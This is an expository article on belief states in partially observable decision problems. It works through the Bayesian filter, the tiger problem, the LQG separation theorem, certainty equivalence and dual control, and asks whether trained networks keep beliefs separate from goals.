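# Belief states in partially observable decision problems, and whether networks should keep beliefs separate from goals

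## Acting without seeing the state: beliefs, costs and a worked example

In a partially observable decision problem, a person or machine has to act, usually many times, without seeing the state of the world that determines what happens next. A doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the infection itself. A robot navigating an office building sees a corridor that looks the same on the fourth floor as on the seventh. Each has to work out what state the world is probably in and choose what to do. Most people would say these are different jobs, because judging how likely the patient is to have the infection is different from judging how bad it would be to miss it.

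In the 1950s and 1960s, control engineers and mathematicians gave a precise form to the intuition that an agent can use the same rule to keep track of the world whatever its goal. This holds for optimal agents in a wide class of problems. It is much less clear whether it holds inside a trained neural network, which often learns to track the world and to act on it together, from one training signal. Researchers have been gathering evidence on this since about 2018.

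### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra described it for AI researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), at a time when many AI planning programs assumed that the state was known.

A POMDP has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and O(o | s′) is the probability that the agent then observes o. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A POMDP also has a reward for each action in each state. Control theorists usually write a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Here, the agent's goal means the whole reward or cost function, and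 an optimal agent gets the highest expected total reward, or equivalently the lowest expected total cost.

The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history, which is all the information the agent has. Yu and Bertsekas (2006), in *On the Approximate Solution of POMDP and the Near-Optimality of Finite-State Controllers*, also let a policy choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. Because the history keeps growing, a summary of fixed size is useful.

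The belief is such a summary: the probability of each hidden state given the history. Control theorists proved in the 1960s that it loses nothing an optimal choice needs. The agent does not have to reread its history to compute the belief, either. It can turn the old belief b into the new belief b′ with a rule called the filter:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent works out the right-hand side for every s′ and then divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The sum over s predicts the state of the world after action a. The factor O(o | s′) corrects that prediction by giving more weight to states that make the latest observation likely. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that leaving out the prediction gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change, a mistake they found in an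 earlier version of their own algorithm.

Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which the prediction matters. A corridor has four squares. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with probability one third on each non-goal square, moves east and does not see the goal. The filter now gives 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736.

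The filter does not use costs or rewards, so an agent trying to stay *out* of the third square would reach the same figures if it had made the same two moves.

### Why the agent's own choices cancel out

*Introduction*, a chapter of online course notes on POMDPs, contains a short proof that goals do not enter the belief through the agent's actions, even though goals shape those actions and the actions are part of the history.

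The probability of a full sequence of states, observations and actions is a product of two kinds of factor. Some describe the world, giving the probability of each state and each observation. The others describe the agent, and under a fixed policy each is 1 if the policy would have chosen that action after that history and 0 if not. The belief in a given state is the total probability of all sequences that fit the history and end in that state, divided by the total for all end states. Because the agent never saw the states, the policy's factors depend only on the history. They are therefore the same in every term of the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, leaving only T, O and the starting probabilities.

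So two agents with different goals and the same history should hold the same belief. Their histories may seldom match, though, because an agent with a lot to lose will observe for longer and reach near-certain beliefs that a careless agent never reaches. The goal influences which beliefs arise, but not the rule that produces them.

One qualification is that the rewards an agent sees as it acts can help to reveal the hidden state. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, observed that the usual filter ignores these rewards. Their modified update uses them, and they report gains in speed and solution quality on several standard problems. An agent that filters this way needs to know the reward function, but it uses the function as evidence about the state, and a second agent with different goals could draw the same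 conclusion from the same rewards.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also introduced an example that has become a standard test. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and doesn't move the tiger. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time and behind the wrong door otherwise. In the original, after the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random behind one of the two doors and the problem continues. From here on, we use a simpler version in which the episode ends when the agent opens a door.

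The two hidden states are tiger on the left and tiger on the right, so the belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. Each update only multiplies one of the old probabilities by 0.85 and the other by 0.15, then rescales them so that they sum to 1.

| Growls heard | Weight on "left" | Weight on "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
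| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.85 |
| left, left | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.970 |
| left, left, left | 0.85 × 0.9698 = 0.8243 | 0.15 × 0.0302 = 0.0045 | 0.995 |
| left, right | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a growl from each side returns the agent to its starting belief. More generally, after L growls from the left and R from the right, the odds that the tiger is on the left are (0.85/0.15) raised to the power L − R, so only the difference between the counts matters. Five growls from the left and two from the right, in any order, give the same probability of 0.995 as three from the left and none from the right. The 1,024 possible histories of ten rounds of listening therefore lead to only 11 different beliefs.

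This sort of compression is common. *Imperfect State Information* (Russo, 2023) gives the example of a website choosing which advertisement to show. Under a convenient choice of starting probabilities, the site's whole belief about an advertisement can be stored as two numbers, one that goes up with each click and one that goes up each time a visitor sees the advertisement and doesn't click.

The best single guess is too coarse a summary. The tiger is most probably on the left whether you have heard one growl from the left or three, but the chance of being wrong is 15% after one and about half a percent after three. That difference matters a great deal when the penalty at stake is 100.

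The agent uses the rewards of +10, −100 and −1 to choose an action, but the table doesn't depend on them. At a belief of 0.5, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, against −1 for listening. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 5 instead of 100, opening a door at that belief would have an expected reward of +2.5, and the table would be the same.

### What "goal-independent belief" could mean for a network

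A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it computes a new vector of activations from the old vector and the latest input, as a filter computes a new belief from the old one. Russo draws this comparison for a network trained to predict the next observation, and treats its activations as an approximate summary of the history. Whether those activations amount to a belief, and whether that belief is independent of the goal, are empirical questions. The answers also depend on which claim is meant, and people could have at least three in mind.

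1. Presence: the network's activations contain the information about the hidden state that the belief contains.
2. Common rule: the network computes that belief from the history by the same rule whatever the goal.
3. Separation: in addition, the goal acts only on the map from belief to action.

These claims rise in strength. Separation implies a common rule, and a common rule implies presence, but neither implication runs backwards.

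The tiger problem shows how each claim can fail. A network rewarded only for listening could do perfectly well without remembering any growls, so presence would fail. The common rule could fail in a network that receives the penalty as an input. Suppose a small penalty calls for a lead of two growls before opening a door, and a large one calls for a lead of three. The network might store the net count and change its threshold. Or it might store a number that moves by a half per growl when the penalty is small and by a third when it is large, and always open a door when the number reaches plus or minus 1. Anyone who knows the penalty can recover the belief from that number, so the information is present, but the update depends on the penalty, which breaks the common rule. Both networks behave identically, so watching them open doors would not show which method each uses.

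Separation can fail even when the common rule holds. A network could keep an accurate count for every penalty but not use it to choose its action. It might instead use a detector for unbroken runs of growls, with the length of run set by the penalty.

That last case has occurred in practice. Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the belief well from the language model OLMo-2-1B, yet the causal test failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the model's full residual stream (the vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to). *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes a related criticism of a well-known 2024 experiment, in which Shai and colleagues found beliefs in a small transformer with a linear probe but did not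 test whether the network used the directions the probe had found. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does test this by intervening on the network, and found that a probe sometimes settles on directions that track the belief but have little effect on the output.

Even a claim that a network contains beliefs needs a control. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), linear probes on trained transformers accounted for between 78% and 93% of the variation in the exact beliefs, depending on the difficulty of the task, but the probes did not do reliably better on trained networks than on untrained ones. The beliefs may have been easy to decode because the recent inputs were, in which case training may have contributed little.

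Engineers can also build the division in by hand. Chattopadhayay and Halder put an ordinary Bayesian filter outside a language model and give the model only the resulting belief, not the log of actions and observations. They do this because a language model may act differently on two logs that imply the same belief, such as "left" and "left, right, left" in the tiger problem, one of their two test environments. They report better returns and more consistent decisions in a preprint, though their filter starts with a correct model of a small world. *DAGR* (2026) describes a family of designs for agents that can pursue many goals, in which one component encodes the state and another encodes the goal. These encodings are combined only in the parts that choose actions and estimate value.

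Other designs let the goal influence beliefs. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) split a language-model agent into a belief model and a policy model, which looks like the textbook arrangement. But the belief model takes the goal as an input at every update, and task success makes up part of its training reward. The researchers wanted the policy's needs to shape the belief, and their agent beat their strongest baseline trained with reinforcement learning by an average of 14.5 percentage points with one base model and 5.3 with another. Those margins do not isolate the effect of giving the belief model the goal, so they are weak evidence against separation. The design does show that an agent can have two modules and still violate both the common rule and separation.

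There is also a more principled reason to expect goals to affect beliefs. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that people and animals have no given set of states to track, and that what counts as a state depends on their current goals. The filter is given the states, T and O, but a learner has to acquire them. Kaelbling and colleagues saw a possible advantage in learning the model together with the policy, because the learner could then ignore distinctions that make no difference to good behaviour.

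An optimal agent may not need an explicit belief. Kaelbling and colleagues converted their solution of the original tiger problem, which has resets and discounted future rewards, into a small graph that an agent can follow to act optimally without computing probabilities. Each node specifies an action, each growl leads to another node, and the agent only has to remember which node it is on. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at the start, the agent keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

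## 1956 to 1968: from the best estimate to the whole distribution

Economists and control engineers began with problems in which the decision maker can ignore far more information than the belief theorem allows in general. In the planning problems that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil studied in the 1950s, the planner needs only the average of each uncertain quantity, not the rest of its distribution. Engineers reached a matching result for noisy machines a few years later. Both results rest on special assumptions about the objective and about how actions affect the world, and researchers did not work out which parts of the results hold without those assumptions until the mid-1960s.

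### Acting on the average

A decision problem has certainty equivalence if it is optimal to act as if the best estimate of the state were the true state. Simon coined the term in 1956, according to *Certainty equivalence*, a companion chapter to *Introduction*. Theil had published a similar result two years earlier.

Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a planner who acts over several periods and learns more along the way. The best policy, which Theil called a strategy, may be very hard to find, so he looked only at its first action. He showed that, under certain conditions, this is the action the planner would choose after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* gives the conditions for a national planning problem, which are that preferences must be quadratic and constraints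 linear. The planner can then solve an ordinary maximisation problem, act on the answer for the first year, and repeat this the next year with new means.

A one-step case shows why the quadratic form matters. Suppose the state x has mean 2 and variance v, and the planner chooses a number u to minimise the expected value of (x + u)² + u². The first term penalises missing a target of zero and the second penalises large actions. The expected cost is

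(2 + u)² + v + u²

The variance v is a separate term that doesn't depend on u. The best control is therefore u = −1 however uncertain the planner is, and uncertainty only raises the expected cost, which is 2 + v.

In his contribution to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil described the decision problem as separating into two steps. The planner first maximises as if nothing were uncertain, then replaces the random quantities in the answer with their expectations. Theil credited the theorem to Simon and pointed to an application in a paint factory.

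In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent found a similar division between forecasting and optimisation for a decision maker who worries that the model is wrong and wants a rule that performs tolerably anyway. The worry changes the forecasts but not the optimisation step. So a preference for caution can enter through the forecasts, even though most people would count it as part of the goal.

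### The separation theorem for linear systems

The engineers' state moves over time, partly in response to their own actions, and they see it through noisy instruments. In the standard model,

x′ = Ax + Bu + w  and  y = Cx + n

where x is the current state, x′ the next state, u the control and y the instrument reading. The engineer knows the matrices A, B and C. The disturbances w and n are random with mean zero, and the cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the control. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG, "Gaussian" being the bell-shaped distribution of the disturbances.

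Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, set out the solution in two lines. The optimal control is u = −Lx̂, where x̂ is the best estimate of the state, and the estimate follows the Kalman filter:

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂)

The filter predicts the next state and then adjusts the prediction in proportion to how far the latest reading was from the expected one. The engineer can compute the matrices K and L independently, K from A, C and the sizes of the disturbances, and L from A, B and the costs. The costs therefore don't affect K, and the sizes of the disturbances don't affect L.

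The one-step case can illustrate both gains if the planner gets a noisy reading before acting. Let the state have mean 2 and variance 1, and let the reading equal the state plus noise of variance 1. The reading and the prior are equally reliable, so K is 1/2, and a reading of 3 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.5. The best control is minus half the estimate, or −1.25. If the penalty on large actions rises from u² to 3u², the best control becomes minus a quarter of the estimate, or −0.625, and the estimate is still 2.5. If instead the penalty stays at u² and the noise variance rises to 3, K falls to 1/4 and the estimate to 2.25, but the best control is still minus half the estimate.

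Over many steps, control could also interfere with estimation, because an action now might make later estimates better or worse. A good controller would then sometimes act just to learn. In the LQG problem, however, no action can affect the accuracy of later estimates. Subtracting the filter's equation from the state's equation gives an equation for the estimation error, and the term Bu appears in both, so it cancels. The error therefore develops in the same way whatever the controller does. It adds a fixed amount to the expected cost, like the v in the one-step case, so acting just to learn has no benefit.

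Joseph and Tou published the result for linear systems in 1961. Wonham's *On the Separation Theorem of Stochastic Control* (1968) cited their paper and a 1964 report by J. E. Potter with the phrase "guidance-navigation separation theorem" in its title. The name fits because navigators work out where the craft is and guidance engineers decide how to steer it.

Wonham also extended the theorem to costs that are not quadratic, for which certainty equivalence may hold only in part. The belief in a linear Gaussian system is a bell curve whose width follows a schedule that neither the readings nor the actions can change. The controller therefore only has to keep track of the centre of the curve, whatever the cost function. But when the cost is not quadratic, it may no longer be right to act as if the state were at the centre. For example, a helmsman passing a reef should steer wider than the best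 estimate of the ship's position would suggest, by a margin that depends on the width of the curve.

### When the best estimate is not enough

Quadratic costs alone do not guarantee certainty equivalence either. Åström's survey discusses a controller that doesn't know how strongly its own actions affect the process. In a simplified version, the process is at 2, the next value will be 2 + bu, and the cost is the square of that value. The controller doesn't know the gain b, which has mean 1 and variance p. The expected cost is

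(2 + u)² + pu²

This time the variance multiplies the control, so the controller can reduce the harm by acting less. The best control is u = −2/(1 + p). When p = 0, it is −2, which brings the process exactly to zero. When p = 1, it is −1, and the expected cost is 2. A controller that treated b as exactly 1 would still choose −2, for an expected cost of 4. Åström called the smaller action "cautious" control, in contrast to certainty-equivalent control.

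Over several steps, caution has a drawback, because larger actions reveal b faster and a controller that barely acts learns almost nothing about it. The best policy has to balance steering against learning, which the Soviet engineer Feldbaum called dual control. To do that, the controller has to account for how uncertain b is and how much each action would reduce that uncertainty, which it can't work out from a single best estimate.

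### Two papers from 1965

Åström came to the subject from industry. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he joined IBM's Nordic Laboratory in 1961, spent part of 1962 and 1963 at IBM's research laboratories in the United States, and then worked on the computer control of paper machines. In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), he dropped the linear equations and quadratic costs. The process moved at random among a finite number of states, and the controller had only partial information about its current state. He wanted the controls that would minimise the expected cost.

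Åström's later survey describes the method, in which the controller treats the whole probability distribution over states as if it were the state. Åström called this distribution the "hyperstate". A controller that keeps the hyperstate up to date always knows it exactly, even though it never sees the underlying state. This turns a problem with missing information into one with complete information, which can in principle be solved by dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of working backwards from the final decision. Åström listed Florentin, Stratonovich and Mortensen among the others who had investigated the same equation in the 1960s.

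Charlotte Striebel approached the problem from statistics. A statistician estimating the unknown mean of a bell curve with a known width can keep only the sample average, because the individual measurements add no information about the mean. The average is then a sufficient statistic. Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965) extended the idea to control, where a summary has to retain whatever the controller needs to choose well. She defined such a summary for general systems with a hidden state and showed that an optimal controller can base its choices on it. The distribution over states always qualifies, but sometimes a much shorter record is enough. An exercise in *Introduction* describes a machine that wears out unseen between inspections. The operator only has to remember the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and how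 long ago that was, because those two facts determine the distribution over its present condition.

Engineers describe this result as a separation too, though they later argued about whether the word was deserved.

### Why the belief is enough

Textbooks now prove the theorem by a short backward induction. The version here follows *Introduction* and uses the states, actions, observations, T and O of a POMDP.

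Suppose the agent makes n decisions, and each one costs c(s, a), which depends on the hidden state s and the action a. The total cost is the sum, and the argument needs it to be a sum, since some other kinds of cost defeat it. Let Vₜ(h) be the lowest expected cost from decision t onwards when the history so far is h. Nothing is left to pay after the last decision, so Vₙ₊₁ = 0. At every earlier point,

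Vₜ(h) = minₐ { E[c(s, a) | h] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o) }

For each action, the agent adds the expected immediate cost to the expected cost of everything that follows, then takes the action with the smallest total. *Introduction* proves that no policy can do better than this, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it takes a minimising action after each history. The formula has to be worked out separately for every possible history, but the theorem removes that need by showing that the history matters only through the belief b.

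**The immediate cost.** The agent doesn't know s, so it weights the cost in each state by the probability of that state:

E[c(s, a) | h] = Σₛ c(s, a) b(s)

An action's expected cost is linear in the belief. In the tiger problem, opening the left door has an expected cost of 110b − 10, where b is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Two histories that give the same belief give the same expected cost for every action.

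**The next belief.** The probability of each possible observation after action a is

P(o | h, a) = Σₛ′ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The history again enters only through b. Once the observation arrives, the filter gives the new belief, F(b, a, o). The current belief and the action therefore fix the probability of every possible next belief. If an agent is 85% sure the tiger is on the left and listens again, it will hear a growl from the left with probability 0.745, which raises the belief to 0.970. Otherwise it will hear a growl from the right, which returns the belief to 0.5.

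**Working backwards.** Suppose that from decision t + 1 onwards the lowest expected cost depends on the belief alone, and call it Wₜ₊₁. This is certainly true after the last decision, when the cost is zero for every history. Putting the two earlier formulas into the equation for Vₜ gives

Wₜ(b) = minₐ { Σₛ c(s, a) b(s) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) Wₜ₊₁(F(b, a, o)) }

The right-hand side depends on the history only through b. So the lowest expected cost at decision t and the actions that achieve it also depend only on the belief. Repeating the argument back to the first decision completes the proof.

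The cost function c appears in the immediate-cost sum and in the minimisation, where it also arrives indirectly through Wₜ₊₁. It does not appear in F or in P(o | b, a), both of which use only T, O and the belief. An engineer who is given a new goal has to recompute W and the policy but can keep the filter. (Costs that the agent sees as it goes along count as observations, as in Izadi and Precup's filter.)

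The table illustrates the division using the tiger problem with three decisions left. It gives the best action and the expected total reward, first with the usual penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door and then with a penalty of 5.

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Decisions left | Penalty 100 | Penalty 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.970 | 1 | open right door, 6.68 | open right door, 9.55 |
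| 0.5 | 1 | listen, −1 | open either door, 2.50 |
| 0.85 | 2 | listen, 3.72 | open right door, 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 3 | listen, 2.72 | listen, 6.75 |

Each entry uses the ones above it. With the penalty at 100, two decisions left and a belief of 0.85, listening gives −1, then leads to the 6.68 with probability 0.745 and to the −1 with probability 0.255, for an expected total of 3.72. Opening the right door at once would give −6.5. The agent with the small penalty opens a door after one growl, while the agent with the large penalty waits for a second. The beliefs in the left-hand column and the probabilities of moving between them are the same for both agents.

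The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy depends only on the belief, but other optimal policies may depend on more. When two actions are equally good, for example, an agent could choose between them using an irrelevant detail of its history and lose nothing. The proof also leaves open how an agent computes its choices. *Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter of control lecture notes, describes the optimal controller as an estimator, which produces the distribution, followed by an actuator, which turns the distribution into a control. An optimal controller can also take the form of a small graph, like the one Kaelbling and colleagues built for the tiger problem.

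### Policy independence and the record of actions

The proof treats the belief as determined by the history, regardless of which policy produced that history. This is valid because the policy's own factors cancel, as described earlier. *Introduction* cites a 1975 paper by Hans Witsenhausen for a general discussion of this policy independence.

The record of actions is essential here because without it, the rule for computing beliefs from observations depends on the policy. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that someone who knows the policy can still compute the belief from the observations alone, since the observations determine what the policy would have done.

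In the four-square corridor, an agent that moved east from its starting belief and didn't see the goal assigned probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to the other three squares. If it had moved west, the same filter would have given 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. An observer who knows the move can work out the agent's belief without knowing its goal, but one who knows only that the agent didn't see the goal square has to infer which way an agent with that goal would have moved.

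A recurrent network that receives observations but not its own past actions must either store those actions or recompute them. If a change of goal changes the actions, it also changes the correct map from observations to beliefs, even though the filter is the same. A researcher who compared two such networks with different goals on identical observations could find different beliefs and wrongly conclude that the goal had altered the filter.

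The cancellation also requires that the policy have no private information about the state. Suppose an onlooker who can see the whole corridor chooses the moves and always sends the agent towards the goal. An order to go west then reveals that the agent is on the fourth square, the only one from which the goal lies to the west. The probability of the order depends on the hidden state, so it no longer cancels, and the agent should treat the order as evidence. An agent that learns from recordings of a better-informed expert faces the same problem.

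A search problem in MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 7* (2015) has a solution simple enough to show the filter and the goal side by side. A site holds a treasure with probability p. Each search costs C and, if the treasure is there, finds it with probability β. After a search that finds nothing, the filter lowers p to

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + 1 − p)

If the treasure is worth V, searching is optimal whenever pβV is at least C. V and C appear only in this comparison. With p starting at 1/2 and β equal to 1/2, failed searches lower the belief to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. At a cost of 1 per search, someone seeking a treasure worth 8 gives up after two failures, and someone seeking a treasure worth 16 gives up after three.

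An agent can deliberately choose which observations to gather based on its goal, and this affects which beliefs occur. For example, *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes problems in which the controls affect both the state and the quality of future measurements.

### A general theorem that was hard to use

Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, extended the theorem by showing that the conversion to a problem with complete information also works for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Kara and Yüksel call it a standard result that the belief is sufficient for problems with a fixed number of decisions and for a large class of problems that go on forever with discounted costs.

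The belief is a general summary of the history, but *Problems with Partial Information* warns that it may not compress the history at all. If the state, the readings and the controls are all real numbers, the history after k steps is a list of 2k + 1 numbers, while a distribution over the real line can take infinitely many numbers to describe. The LQG problem avoids this because its belief is a bell curve, which needs only a mean and a variance. The chapter also warns that although the controller can be split into an estimator and an actuator, the two cannot be designed independently outside special cases like LQG, because the best control must account for its effect on later estimates.

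In the mid-1970s Åström wrote that the intense interest of the 1960s in the general, nonlinear theory had ended in despair and that the theory had found no practical applications. For a state with only three continuous coordinates, the function W has to assign a value to every probability distribution over three-dimensional space, and even storing W was a serious problem. The linear theory, which uses a single best estimate, was meanwhile in use on paper machines and in the design of autopilots for supertankers.

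## 1971 to 1978: where the cost enters the solution

Engineers could not store the function W when the hidden state was continuous. With finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, a computer can store it exactly. Smallwood and Sondik showed this in 1973 in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, using machine maintenance as their example. They found that when a finite number of decisions remain, the best expected reward is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the belief. With two hidden states, its graph is a chain of straight segments whose slope never decreases from left to right. The goal helps determine where these segments lie, but it doesn't affect the beliefs along the horizontal axis.

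### One payoff for each hidden state

Let a plan be an action to take now, together with a choice of later actions for every observation that might follow. If the agent commits to a plan and the true state is s, the plan has a definite expected total reward, α(s). A plan therefore comes with a list of payoffs, one for each hidden state. An agent that doesn't know the state weights the payoffs by its belief:

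value of the plan = Σₛ α(s) b(s)

This is linear in the belief. With finitely many decisions left there are finitely many plans, and an optimal agent takes the best of them, so W(b) is the largest of a finite set of linear functions. That makes it piecewise linear and convex. (If the agent minimises costs instead, W is the smallest of the set and bends the other way.)

The payoffs can be built up backwards from the last decision. If a plan starts with action a and continues with a plan whose payoffs are αₒ after observation o, then

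α(s) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₒ O(o | s′) αₒ(s′)

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. In the tiger problem with two decisions left, consider the plan "listen, then open the right door after a growl from the left, and otherwise listen again". If the tiger is on the left, the plan gives −1 for listening, then 10 with probability 0.85 or −1 with probability 0.15, for a total of 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, the total is −16.85. An agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left values the plan at 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85, or 3.72. The earlier calculation with beliefs gave the same figure.

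The reward function is used to compute α but not b, so a new penalty in the tiger problem changes only the payoffs in α. T and O, however, are used to compute both. If the growls became less reliable, the agent would have to revise its payoffs as well as the filter that updates b.

### The last decision

With one decision left, the agent can't use anything it hears, so listening just leaves both doors shut for a reward of −1. If b is again the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100, which is higher than −1 only when b is above 0.9. With a penalty of 20 instead of 100, the expected reward is 30b − 20 and the threshold falls to 19/30, or about 0.63.

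| Penalty for the tiger's door | Expected reward for opening the right door | Opens it when b is above | Action at b = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 110b − 100 | 0.9 | listen |
| 20 | 30b − 20 | 0.63 | open the right door |
| 5 | 15b − 5 | 0.5 | open the right door |

With a penalty of L, opening a door is better than listening when the agent's belief that the door is safe exceeds (L − 1)/(L + 10). When L is below 12, this threshold is less than one half, so the agent always opens whichever door is more likely to be safe. Two agents with the same belief of 0.85 can therefore act differently if their payoffs differ.

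These formulas also suggest how a probe could mislead. Suppose a network receives the penalty as an input and stores only the expected reward for opening the right door. At a penalty of 100, that reward is 110b − 100, so a linear probe could recover b exactly and the network would pass a test for presence. At a penalty of 20, however, the network would store a belief of 0.85 as 5.5, and the probe fitted at the first penalty would give a belief of 0.96. The stored number would already depend on the goal before the network chose an action, but a researcher who tested only one penalty would not detect this.

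### More decisions and more plans

Payoff vectors make an exact solution possible in principle, but the number of plans grows very quickly. In the tiger problem there are 3 plans with one decision left (open left, open right or listen). With two left there are 11, because the agent can open either door at once, or listen and then follow one of the 3 shorter plans for each of the two growls it might hear. The count rises to 123 with three decisions left, 15,131 with four and about 229 million with five.

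The agent can discard most of these plans because they are not the best choice at any belief. All 3 plans are best somewhere with one decision left, but only 5 of the 11 are with two left and 9 of the 123 with three. Smallwood and Sondik outlined an algorithm that exploits the piecewise-linear form. *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) corrected their published version and added a faster method. The pruned solution also shows that the agent's behaviour depends on how many decisions are left, even when its goal is fixed. With a penalty of 100, the belief at which the agent opens the right door rises from 0.9 with one decision left to 0.969 with two and 0.980 with three, because an agent with more decisions left can listen for another growl before opening a door.

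In 1978 Sondik extended the approach to problems that go on forever, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. Costs are discounted, so each step's cost counts for a fixed fraction less than the previous step's. These problems have no last decision to work back from, and W may have infinitely many segments. Sondik identified a class of policies, which he called finitely transient, whose cost functions are still piecewise linear, and he used them to approximate other policies. He then combined the approximations with Howard's policy improvement, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and replaces it with a better one.

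Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, showed that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by dividing the space of beliefs into finitely many regions and taking a single action throughout each one. This is possible because discounting makes rewards far enough in the future hardly count, so a long finite problem closely approximates an endless one. Changing the goal can change the regions, but not the space of beliefs they divide.

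### What another growl is worth

Information has value because W bends. Before an observation arrives, the agent can list the beliefs it might move to, and their probability-weighted average is its present belief. If these beliefs all lie on one straight segment of W, the average of their values equals the value of the present belief, so the observation has no value. If they lie on either side of a bend, the average of their values is higher than the value of the present belief.

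Suppose an agent is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left and could hear one more growl before its last decision. The growl would move its belief up to 0.995 or back to 0.85, whatever the penalty for opening the tiger's door. If the penalty is 5, the agent would open the right door in either case, so the growl is worth nothing to it. If the penalty is 100, the agent would leave the doors shut at 0.85, and the growl is worth 0.92. This is slightly less than the penalty of 1 for listening, so the agent opens the right door at 0.97 when it has two decisions left.

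An agent that acts on the most likely state misses this value because it treats that state as certain. If it knew where the tiger was, it would do best to open the safe door at once, for a reward of 10. Listening first would reduce that to 9, so it never listens. At the initial belief of 0.5, it has to pick a door arbitrarily, for an expected reward of −45.

With three decisions left, the optimal plan is to listen twice, open the other door if both growls come from the same side, and otherwise pay for a third growl and leave the doors shut. The two growls agree with probability 0.745, correctly with probability 0.7225 and wrongly with probability 0.0225. The expected total is

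−2 + 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 − 0.255 × 1 = 2.72

So certainty equivalence makes the agent 47.72 worse off. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because the agent opens a door before it has anything to estimate from.

### When acting affects what the controller learns

Engineers met the same failure in continuous systems. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) said that a control has a dual effect if it changes the uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself. They also distinguished feedback policies from closed-loop policies. A feedback policy, in their terms, uses past measurements but ignores future ones, so it learns only by accident. A closed-loop policy anticipates future measurements and can act to make them more useful.

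Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured the difference in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*. They simulated a controller that must hold an upward-drifting process near zero for two periods without knowing its gain, which is how strongly its control acts. In one case the unknown gain had a mean of zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats such a gain as exactly zero, which would make control useless, so it applies none and never learns which way its control pushes. Its expected cost was 24.10. The best first control was 1.67, which reduced the expected cost to 17.60.

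In another case the gain had a mean of −0.5, and certainty equivalence failed in the opposite way. The controller treated its estimate as exact and started with a control of 5.30, when the best was 2.46. Its cost was 17.18, compared with a best of 12.50. The extra cost was much smaller in some other cases, about 5% in one.

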